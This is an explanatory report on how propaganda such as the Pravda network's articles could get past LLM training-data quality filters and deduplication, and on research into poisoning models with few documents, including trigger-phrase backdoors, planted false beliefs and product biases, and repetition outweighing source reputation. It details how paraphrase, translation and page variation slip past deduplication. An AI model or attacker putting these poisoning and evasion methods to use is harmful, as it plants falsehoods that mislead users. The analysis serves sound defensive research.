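Nearly every Wikipedia article reaches the pool from which a developer chooses training text, while a propaganda site's article first has to get through quality filters and deduplication. The ambulance example assumed that 2% of such articles get through. A propagandist needs a trusted intermediary less if the true figure is much higher, but may have no other way to get propaganda into the pool if it is close to zero.

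### How a quality classifier scores a page

A developer who builds a quality classifier starts with two sets of pages. The positive examples come from sources that the developer considers good, and the negative examples are usually random pages from a web crawl. A program learns which words and short phrases are more common in one set than in the other, and gives each a weight. To score a new page, it combines the weights of the words on that page:

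score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)), where t is a constant plus the weights of the page's words

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the pages above a cut-off.

OpenAI built the filter for GPT-3 in this way. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Instead of a fixed cut-off, OpenAI's 2020 paper describes a rule with a random element, which works out as:

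chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9)

A page that scored 0 on OpenAI's quality filter had a 0.2% chance of getting through, compared with 2.6% for a page that scored 0.5 and 42% for one that scored 0.9. Most of the web scored badly. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) estimates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of the text.

Other filters measure likeness to Wikipedia more directly. CCNet, a set of programs that Facebook researchers published in 2020, trains a small language model on Wikipedia text and calculates how well that model predicts each web page. The measure is perplexity:

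perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each token)

A low perplexity means that the page reads much like Wikipedia.

### Pages that Wikipedia cites

Meta used both methods for LLaMA in 2023. It removed low-quality pages with a small language model. It then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded any page the classifier didn't label as a reference.

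This design connects the two routes. If an editor cites a propaganda site on Wikipedia, the cited page can become a positive example for the classifier. The classifier may then score similar pages slightly higher, including pages that nobody has cited, so a single citation could in principle help the site's other articles get into the training data.

In practice the effect would almost certainly be tiny. Suppose a developer uses 200,000 positive examples, about as many as *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used for each classifier in a large comparison of filtering methods. Even if the set included all 133 Pravda pages linked from English Wikipedia, they would make up only 0.07% of it. If all 133 contained a word that normally appears on 1% of both positive and negative pages, the share of positive pages with that word would rise to 1.07%. In this kind of classifier a word's weight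 roughly follows the ratio between its shares of positive and negative pages, so a page containing the word that would have scored 0.50 would now score 0.52.

A real set would probably include fewer Pravda pages than that, because English Wikipedia has tens of millions of references and a developer needs only a sample. If the total is 40 million, a random sample of 200,000 would contain, on average, less than one of the 133. If a developer somehow included all 1,907 links across every language edition, Pravda pages would make up almost 1% of the examples, and the same page's score would rise to about 0.66. But LLaMA's developers kept only English pages from Common Crawl, and most of those links are on Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedia. The network's Western-language sites can't have influenced LLaMA itself, because Meta released it four months before the first of them appeared.

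It is unclear whether Meta kept the references classifier. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 lists a classifier of this kind among several that the developers tried, including some trained on page-quality labels generated by Llama 2, but doesn't specify which they used to select the final data.

### Fluent writing and reliable reporting

A propagandist would gain much more from writing like a newspaper than from getting a page into a quality filter's positive examples. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description to find out what kinds of writing it favoured. Their positive examples were equal amounts of text from Wikipedia, books and a public copy of WebText. The rebuilt filter distinguished this text from ordinary Common Crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American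 high-school newspapers.

Subject and style had a large effect on scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, while using the first or second person took off 5. Articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas also scored higher, though each effect was modest. State propaganda is mostly about politics and often takes the form of an impersonal news report, so the same tendencies would raise its scores.

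Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 9,900 articles from news sources rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from sources rated low. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the share of articles above any given score differed between the groups by no more than about two percentage points, by the standard formula for the test they used.

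Two of the articles from unreliable sources, both containing Covid-19 disinformation, scored 0.93 and 0.98. OpenAI's rule would have kept pages with those scores 54% and 84% of the time.

The ratings applied to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets publish some accurate articles. The sample also consisted of popular news sites with a range of political leanings, not foreign state media in particular, so it is a poor guide to how filters treat the Pravda network's worst translations, like the French article about "The Column". But a professionally edited RT article would probably pass a quality filter about as easily as a reliable newspaper's.

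Fluent propaganda can therefore pass this kind of filter without going through an intermediary. At this stage, Wikipedia has a large advantage only over badly written propaganda, and language models have made fluent text very cheap to produce.

### The move away from Wikipedia as the standard

Developers have since found better positive examples than Wikipedia. Li, Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on different sets of positive examples. They used each classifier to select the top-scoring 10% of the same web text, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. They averaged each model's results on 22 tests, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score.

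| Positive examples | Average result |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and plain-language explanations | 41.0 |
| Mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Popular web pages | 34.7 |

The winning examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used both sources and added two collections of chatbot conversations.

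These classifiers aren't trained on pages cited by Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia footnote can no longer affect the scores. A page now scores well if it reads like a clear explanation or a chatbot's answer. The ambulance story might score lower as a short news item than as an article explaining why the mayor sold the ambulances. Propagandists who write with chatbots may produce the favoured style without trying. Olmo 3's developers ranked each topic separately, so in their system the story would have to outscore other political pages but not science lessons.

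Li, Fang and colleagues also tested a filter based on links, which is closer to what people usually mean by a trusted source. They scored pages with PageRank, which measures how well other pages link to a page, and kept the top fifth. In a test with smaller models, this lowered the average score from 27.5 to 26.1. A developer who goes by such results has no reason to prefer well-linked pages when filtering, although links still affect which pages Common Crawl collects.

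A false story about a small port would barely affect scores on tests of textbook knowledge and common sense, so a filter could let in more propaganda than other filters and still rank first on those tests.

### What deduplication removes

Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Basic filters for spam, length, repetition and language reduced these to 38.7 billion. Three stages of deduplication then removed three-quarters of those.

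| Stage | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

For the first stage, Ettinger and colleagues computed a short code from the text of each document and kept one document for each code. For the second, they used a quick method to find groups of documents that were probably alike, and then compared the documents in each group by Jaccard similarity:

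similarity = text sequences found in both documents ÷ text sequences found in either

Suppose two propaganda sites publish the same article, which contains 300 sequences, and each page adds 15 sequences of its own from menus and footers. The similarity is 300 ÷ 330, or 0.91, and deduplication would probably remove one copy. If somebody rewrites every other sentence, the two versions share half their sequences and the similarity falls to about 0.33. A translation shares almost nothing with the original except names and numbers. For a separate collection of academic papers, the developers looked for pairs that were at least 75% similar, and both the rewritten article and the translation would fall well below that threshold.

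The third stage removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 English words), keeping at least one copy of each. This cut the amount of text by 14% but removed few whole documents.

Deduplication may leave several copies of the same propaganda. Forty pages with the ambulance story might all differ slightly because of their menus, so the first stage would miss them. The developers ran the second stage separately on 32 parts of the collection. If they assigned pages to the parts at random, the forty pages would fall into about 23 of the parts, and one page would remain in each. They also ran the third stage on separate parts, so it would probably remove only a few more.

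Still, deduplication greatly reduces the value of repetition. It matters less for a campaign that translates its articles, as the Pravda network does. Translating wouldn't help the campaign in an English-only collection such as Olmo 3's, but a multilingual model's training data could keep one version in each language. *TildeOpen LLM* gives an example with ordinary text. When its developers tested what their model had memorised, they found a long set of medical instructions that appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in a collection of translations, with translated versions in other languages as well.

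Li, Fang and colleagues tried removing documents that contain similar information even if the wording differs. This might catch paraphrases of the ambulance story, but the average result fell slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1, so developers have little incentive to use it.

FineWeb's developers deliberately kept text that was repeated between crawls, because models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated text did worse. Li, Haider and colleagues examined 3,000 state-media articles that FineWeb contained more than once. In 59% of cases the copies were identical, and in the rest they differed only slightly, in headers, footers or layout. Deduplication across the whole collection would have removed most of the extra copies.

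Llama 3.1 could recite an RT article that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. Those copies may not explain the memorisation, because Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes removing repeated web addresses and near-copies across the whole dataset. If that worked as intended, the 17 copies may have counted as one. The model might instead have memorised the article from altered copies on other sites, or from copies that deduplication missed.

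Deduplication also removes copies of reliable reporting. If 200 newspapers print a news agency's denial of the ambulance story word for word, deduplication should remove most of the copies. A lie that propagandists have paraphrased fifty times could then appear in the training data more often than a denial that many more outlets had published.

### How much propaganda gets through

No one appears to have published the share of state-media or Pravda pages that pass an AI developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. In a simulation, they replaced comments on archived web pages with planted text and ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters.

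Of the pages whose planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their ordinary comments. Basic rules, such as those on length and repetition, let through 28.8% of the pages with planted text. The English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier, the least strict of the three, passed 47.1% of what was left.

These rates may not hold for propaganda sites, because the planted text averaged under 40 words and the filters were mostly scoring the page around it. The experiment is closer to the trusted-intermediary route, where a false claim under a well-written newspaper article could pass the filters because of the article's quality. Graf and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived when a language model rewrote the text, a step some developers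 now apply to much of their data.

If 5.5% of the 2,000 propaganda articles in the ambulance example got through, their weight would be 110 instead of 40, before any losses to deduplication. With three copies of Wikipedia, the model would then have to give each Wikipedia passage about nine times as much credence as each propaganda article for the two routes to have equal effect.

*TildeOpen LLM* provides direct evidence that ordinary filters miss propaganda. The model's developers took much of their text from CulturaX, FineWeb-2 and other collections that had already been filtered. They report that the Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda even after they had blocked listed domains. To remove it, they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and dropped those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, roughly 5% of the documents. They knew of no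 earlier model whose developers had filtered for state propaganda in this way. The method would also remove independent Russian journalism about the war, and the 5% is not an estimate of how much of the text was propaganda.

Li, Haider and colleagues found that 118 million state-media pages, from controlled and independent outlets together, remained after filtering in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Calculating a pass rate would also require the number of pages that the filters rejected. A researcher could use Common Crawl's public index of saved pages to count each outlet's pages before filtering, then compare that count with the number that remained. The same method would work for the roughly 40,000 English Pravda articles in Common Crawl once a developer releases a filtered collection that covers late 2025.

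## Whether a small number of documents can change a model

Forty copies of the ambulance story, if they pass the filters, would be a tiny part of a training mix of about six trillion tokens. So would all 1,907 Wikipedia links to the Pravda network. Experiments suggest that so little text can change a model on some claims but not on others, depending mainly on how much other text in the training data covers the same point.

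### The 250-document result

The main evidence against the objection comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then gibberish. They wanted to plant a backdoor, so that a model would produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

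With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, even though the largest trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. The success of a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples in the training text, and hardly at all on their share of it.

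The Pravda network publishes 250 articles about every twenty minutes, but the experiment doesn't show that this many would change a model's account of who started the war in Ukraine. Only the poisoned documents contain the trigger phrase, so the model learns what should follow it from them alone, and adding more ordinary documents does little to counteract them. A claim about a disputed event is different, because the model also trains on text that contradicts it.

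Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they note that more complex behaviour may require more documents.

### Overriding what a model already knows

Studies of false beliefs are more relevant to propaganda. A model's "belief" here just means the version of a fact that it tends to give and use. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wanted to know whether developers could reliably change such beliefs for safety purposes. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents from an imaginary world in which a false claim was true. They then fine-tuned a finished chatbot model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. (Fine-tuning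 means training a finished model a little further.)

They did this for 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and some were absurd, such as a different law of gravity. With 500 documents, the models mostly kept the true version. They typically began to adopt the false version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, which is 8 to 40 times the number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The least plausible claims needed more documents.

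After training on 40,000 documents, the models usually kept to a plausible false claim even when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns.

For the more plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set of different ones. For one of the absurd claims, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. A developer who repeats a source or has a model rewrite it could therefore unintentionally make any propaganda in it more effective.

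The range of 2,000 to 10,000 is still a poor guide to ordinary pretraining. The false documents made up half of the fine-tuning text, and the model was trained on them last. Waight and colleagues' experiment with 6,400 scripted Chinese articles has the same weakness. The false documents were also unusually effective, since each was written only to reinforce one claim, while a Pravda article may mention a claim only in passing. Overriding well-established knowledge in pretraining probably takes more documents.

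In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the balance between true and false training text. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on short texts about 52 general-knowledge questions, such as which animal runs fastest. Some texts gave the right answer (the cheetah) and the others a wrong one (the tiger).

| Share of the texts that were false | Model's answers that were false |
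|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The left-hand column shows false text as a share of the text about the same facts, not of the whole training collection. When true and false texts were equally common, the models gave the false answer only about three times in ten, presumably because earlier training had taught them the right one. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for false shares of 50% and above, but the detailed results support it only for 90% and above.

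Propaganda is unlikely to make up even 10% of the English text that a model sees on a subject such as the invasion of Ukraine. It could make up close to 100% of the text on the ambulance story, since nobody else has written about it. Churina and colleagues found that familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is some evidence against the idea that obscure facts are the easiest to change. But all 52 facts they tested were the kind that might come up in a school quiz, so the result may not apply to events that a model has hardly read about.

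A model can also give a false answer without relying on it much elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on a thousand false statements about each of several capitals, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. With half as many false statements, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

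A further test used a guessing game in which the model answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule picked a city from its answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models trained on the false capital than for models trained on true statements. An audit that asks only direct questions may therefore overstate how far a false claim has spread through a model's other answers. It can also miss a loss of accuracy in those answers. Overall accuracy in the game fell by up to 26 points, partly because the rule more often picked a third city, which can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

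### Planted preferences in pretraining

All three of those studies started with a trained model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false claims during pretraining, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They planted conversations that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The bias needed no trigger and was still measurable after post-training, but the planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in the 250-document experiment. The researchers tried smaller doses only for a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which survived post-training at 0.001%.

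Graf and colleagues later tested smaller doses without a trigger. They planted short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows how much this rate changed in their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) compared with a model trained on clean text.

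| Planted share of pretraining text | Change after pretraining | Change after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The lowest dose was roughly 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 that reliably planted a backdoor. It moved the model's preferences by 11 points, but most of that shift disappeared when the researchers taught the model to follow instructions. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining two or three points could be chance. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Passages without conversation labels, which are closer to ordinary web text, left no effect in the largest model after instruction training, even at the highest dose.

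The two studies got different results for how much of the effect post-training removes. They used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues added a stage of training on people's preferences between answers, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. Both tested models that are small by current standards. A preference between two carmakers may be easier to train away than a specific fact, so these results don't rule out a lasting effect from a small number of false news reports.

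### A test with real Wikipedia edits

The most direct test of whether Wikipedia editing affects language models concerns animal welfare. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) used three methods to study the influence of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that had made 125 edits to 115 articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so the study tested the influence of accurate edits rather than false ones.

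The first, TrackStar, compares how training on a passage would change a model's weights with how training on a question and its answer would. A close match suggests that the passage is relevant to the question. The researchers used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank 36 sections that the group had written and 36 others from the same articles. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the group's sections filled 68% of the top five places. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they filled 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

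The second method, MAGIC, estimates how much worse a model would do on a question if a particular passage had been missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They repeated this with the passages in five different orders. For the animal welfare questions, all ten of the most influential passages were the group's in every run. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were the group's.

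For the third test, they fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the group's passages and another on the random ones. The copy trained on the group's passages had a perplexity of 8.4 on the animal welfare text (lower is better), compared with 12.4 for the copy trained on random passages and 11.9 for the original model.

The evidence is much weaker than Brazilek and colleagues' conclusion that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes" how models handle its subject. In the second test, half of the training text came from the campaign, and the other half was about unrelated subjects. Almost any passages about animal welfare, whoever wrote them, would probably have beaten random ones on questions about that subject. The first test used better controls, taken from the same articles, but they were also about other matters, such as store locations. The researchers acknowledge that they would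 need animal welfare text by other people to isolate the effect of the group's framing.

The third test has another problem. The abstract describes the animal welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But according to the methods section, the researchers scored each model on the same two sets of text they had used for training. A model usually predicts text better after training on it, whatever the text is about.

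The three tests measured how well models predict text. They did not examine what a chatbot would tell a user, as the researchers acknowledge. All three disclose ties to animal welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits.

The paper also argues that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models. That estimate relies on developers giving Wikipedia extra weight in "every known pretraining mixture", which isn't true of OLMo 2 or Olmo 3. It also treats the edits as part of the small model's original training on about a trillion tokens, when they made up half of a tiny fine-tuning set. If the passages averaged 200 tokens each, they would make up about one in every 370 million of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens.

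Brazilek and colleagues reply that news reports and press releases contain the same facts and so reinforce the edits. That is probably true, but a model would then learn much of the same information without Wikipedia. A better experiment would train two models on the same realistic mix of data, one with the edits and one without, and compare their answers. This would be expensive for a small research group, but an AI company could do it with models of modest size.

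### Edits that editors have already undone

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that a malicious Wikipedia edit can reach developers even if other editors later revert it, because the snapshots that developers download can preserve it. They notified Wikipedia and proposed defences, including a delay before new text enters a snapshot, to give editors time to correct it.

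The larger change since then is in how developers use Wikipedia. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. They estimated that tampering with Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo model, could affect up to 0.27% of the total. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so even someone who rewrote every article would control less than 0.1%.

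So briefly vandalising Wikipedia now has less effect on pretraining, at least for developers who use it as the Allen Institute does. Midtraining is a partial exception, because a model may generate many questions from the vandalised passage.

### Claims with little competing text

Even when no other text contradicts a claim, it has to appear in the training text more than once or twice for a model to learn it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of training with low-precision arithmetic, reports that models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in natural text. It took about 10 to 100 appearances for recall to reach the levels the researchers were measuring. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), small models learned invented facts fastest over the first 300 or so exposures, and their learning levelled off at around 1,000. The leading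 models are far larger and may need fewer exposures.

At Olmo 3's average pretraining rates, the forty surviving propaganda articles and four Wikipedia passages would give the model about 25 exposures to the ambulance story. That might be enough for the model to learn it, though exposures in different languages may not add together. The Wikipedia passages alone would supply fewer than three exposures, which probably isn't enough. But if a developer had a model rewrite one of these passages as intensively as the SYNTH collection does, that passage could supply 20.

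An experiment with real misinformation also suggests that specific, poorly known details are vulnerable. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model further on text that included 100 passages from these posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve requests didn't mention arson.

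In 15 of 36 answers, the model said that police had arrested people for arson. It did so in three answers after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up test, the model still learned the false claim from passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described it as "arrests for arson".

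A hundred passages is a realistic number for a propaganda campaign, but the test conditions made them more likely to have an effect. They made up 1.76% of the training text, more than 40 times Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and came late in training. The results also varied between training runs, from two false answers out of twelve to eight. The case is useful because the model seems to have known little about the arrests beforehand, so the false account had little accurate knowledge to displace. When the researchers asked how many people police had charged, none of the fully trained models gave the correct figure of 24, whichever version of the text they had trained on.

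When a subject is invented, there are no accurate documents to compete with the false ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes an experiment with a made-up disease called "bixonimania". In early 2024, researchers published two blog posts and two obviously silly research papers about it, with a lead author on the papers whose name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots later described the disease as real. Four documents are far fewer than the training studies would suggest are needed, but chatbots may have found them by searching the web, where one page can be enough. Other people may also have repeated the claim before any model trained on it.

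A small number of documents is therefore most likely to change a model's answers when the claim is specific, other sources have hardly covered the subject, and nobody has published a denial. The invented sale of ambulances meets all three conditions, while a claim that Ukraine started the war meets none, and a few thousand links or edits would probably not visibly change what a model learns about it in training. Most of the Pravda network's output concerns the war and other heavily reported politics, but it publishes so much that even a small share about obscure events would give a model many claims that nothing in its training data contradicts.

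## Whether models believe reputable sources more

In the ambulance example, the model would have to weight each Wikipedia passage about three to nine times as heavily as each propaganda article for the two routes to have equal influence. A model could favour reputable sources only in training, only when answering, or at both stages. In training, it could do so by learning more from reputable sites' text than from other sites'. When answering, it could do so by relying on the more reputable source when a search returns two pages that disagree.

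### Source markers in training

The best evidence that a model can learn more from some sources than from others comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), a study of how many facts models can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, university, employer and so on. In one experiment, an eighth of the training text, which they called useful, described a limited group of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths was junk, meaning biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that hardly anyone in it appeared twice.

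| Training text | Useful knowledge stored, compared with useful text alone |
|---|---|
| Useful text and junk | As little as one-twentieth |
| The same, with a marker before each useful text | About half |
| Useful text and highly repetitive junk, about only 1,000 people | No loss |

The marker was a single special token with no meaning of its own, and nothing in the training indicated that marked text was worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding it to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph of Wikipedia. They conclude that models can identify on their own which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

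But "useful" here means that the facts were repeated, whether or not they were true. All the biographies were invented, and the junk differed only in that its facts never recurred. Wikipedia's facts recur across the web, but so do the Pravda network's claims. The marker increased the amount of knowledge a small model stored about tenfold, which is more than the three to nine times that the ambulance example requires. However, the experiment included no conflicts between sources, so it didn't measure which of two contradictory claims a model adopts.

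Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to measuring how much a model believes a source. They took an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it on questions and answers about famous people, with a random string in place of each name. Separate definitions stated which person each string stood for. Definitions that began with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those that began with another tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without matching questions and answers. When they asked about the new strings, the model relied more on definitions with the tag that had marked correct definitions before.

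The effect was small, but it first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, so it may be stronger in today's leading models. When the researchers asked directly whom a new string stood for, the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen, even compared with those that had the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on everything in one stage. If ordinary training works in a similar way, a propaganda site at a new address might not be at a disadvantage for having no track record.

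### Web addresses in training text

A page's web address is the obvious marker for real training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their model, trained on 160 billion tokens, scored as well on ten general tests as a standard model trained on 240 billion.

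The researchers got the same average score when they replaced every domain with a random string, so that result doesn't show that models use a site's reputation. The strings still showed which pages came from the same site, and this seems to be what helped. A model could work out from the pages themselves that one group is more informative than another, without recognising the name "Wikipedia".

The model did learn to associate web addresses with kinds of text. On one test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the researchers put the address of a trivia site before each question and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. This shows that an address can change what a model writes, but it doesn't show that the model absorbed fewer claims from 4chan in training.

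The benefit of adding addresses is also less certain than it first appeared. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that training on 60 billion tokens with full addresses matched training on 100 billion without them, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. They could not reproduce the gain with Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because their data and tests differed. Both studies measured general knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model is more likely to accept a false claim when a reputable address appears above it.

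### Telling sources apart by style

The main objection to all these experiments is that ordinary training text usually doesn't include its web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, argue that models therefore have to distinguish sources mostly by superficial features of style. Some pages name their publisher in the text, as news agency reports often do, but this is not a reliable cue.

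Models seem to be good at recognising style. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to guess who wrote a *Guardian* article from their models' internal state after at most 100 tokens. The classifier picked the right one of 13 authors every time when it used the models' later layers. A model that keeps this much information about style can presumably tell an encyclopedia from a forum.

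If models learn more from text that reads like an encyclopedia, a Wikipedia editor who paraphrases the ambulance story also makes it more persuasive to them. But propagandists can copy that style without Wikipedia, and style is a poor guide to accuracy, as the rebuilt GPT-3 filter's scores for news outlets showed. Any extra credence that a model learns to give the style would therefore apply to anyone who uses it.

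None of this work measures the ratio needed for the ambulance example. A direct test would add two conflicting versions of an invented event to a model's training data, one in Wikipedia articles and the other in articles from obscure news sites, then vary the number of copies until the model was equally likely to give either version.

### How models rank the sources they are given

When a chatbot searches the web, the results it receives usually show where each page came from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the source affects which page a model believes when pages conflict. They used 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented every person, place, newspaper and government agency in the test so that no model could answer from memory.

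Each question came with two short tables that disagreed on one detail, such as somebody's nationality, and the model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers asked once without naming any sources and once with a source above each table, and calculated:

source preference = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them

A positive result means that naming the sources helped A. The researchers also repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position.

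Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Every model gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one labelled as having none. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a government label moved the answer by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when it came from a social media user. For that model, having any source mattered much more than having an official one, and a propaganda site can supply a source as easily as a newspaper can.

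The ranking reflects types of institution, not their honesty. A model that applied it to the war in Ukraine might favour a statement from the Russian defence ministry over a post by a local resident. Schuster and colleagues used only fictional American-style institutions, so their results don't show whether models rank governments known for propaganda lower than other governments.

### Repetition against reputation

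The researchers then gave the lower-ranked source an advantage in numbers. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways.

| Social media claim | Average shift in source preference | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
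| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

Nearly all the effect comes from repeating the text. A second copy of one user's claim adds no evidence, yet it was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government source. Naming a second user above a single copy adds a second source, but it had little effect. Schuster and colleagues point out that people also tend to judge a statement as more accurate after seeing it twice.

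Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Those who think trusted intermediaries do more harm can point out that models tend to favor the more reputable source when each claim appears once. On an obscure subject, a search may well return only one page for each side. Those who stress direct crawling can reply that one extra copy was enough to make models favor the least trusted source, and that making copies costs the Pravda network almost nothing. A Wikipedia sentence with two footnotes resembles the third row of the table, so extra citations may add little to its weight.

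The two routes can also work together, since a Wikipedia article that repeats a propaganda page's story gives the model both a second copy of the story and a more reputable source for it. Schuster and colleagues did not test that combination.

The experiment probably exaggerates the power of copying. The repeated tables were identical, the models had to answer at once without reasoning, and neither claim was more plausible than the other. Real copies differ in wording, and a search system could drop duplicates before they reached the model, as developers do with training data. The effect of repetition on truth ratings also varied between models in a test described in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), where models read a simulated news feed and then rated statements. At least one model rated statements it had seen before as slightly less true. Repetition, the choice of model and the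 kind of rating together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings.

Developers can also train models to be less swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues first told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but often failed to restore the original ranking of sources. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating a social media claim from 33.2 points to 7.2. It is unknown whether it would work as well on real web pages.

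### Reliable and unreliable news sites

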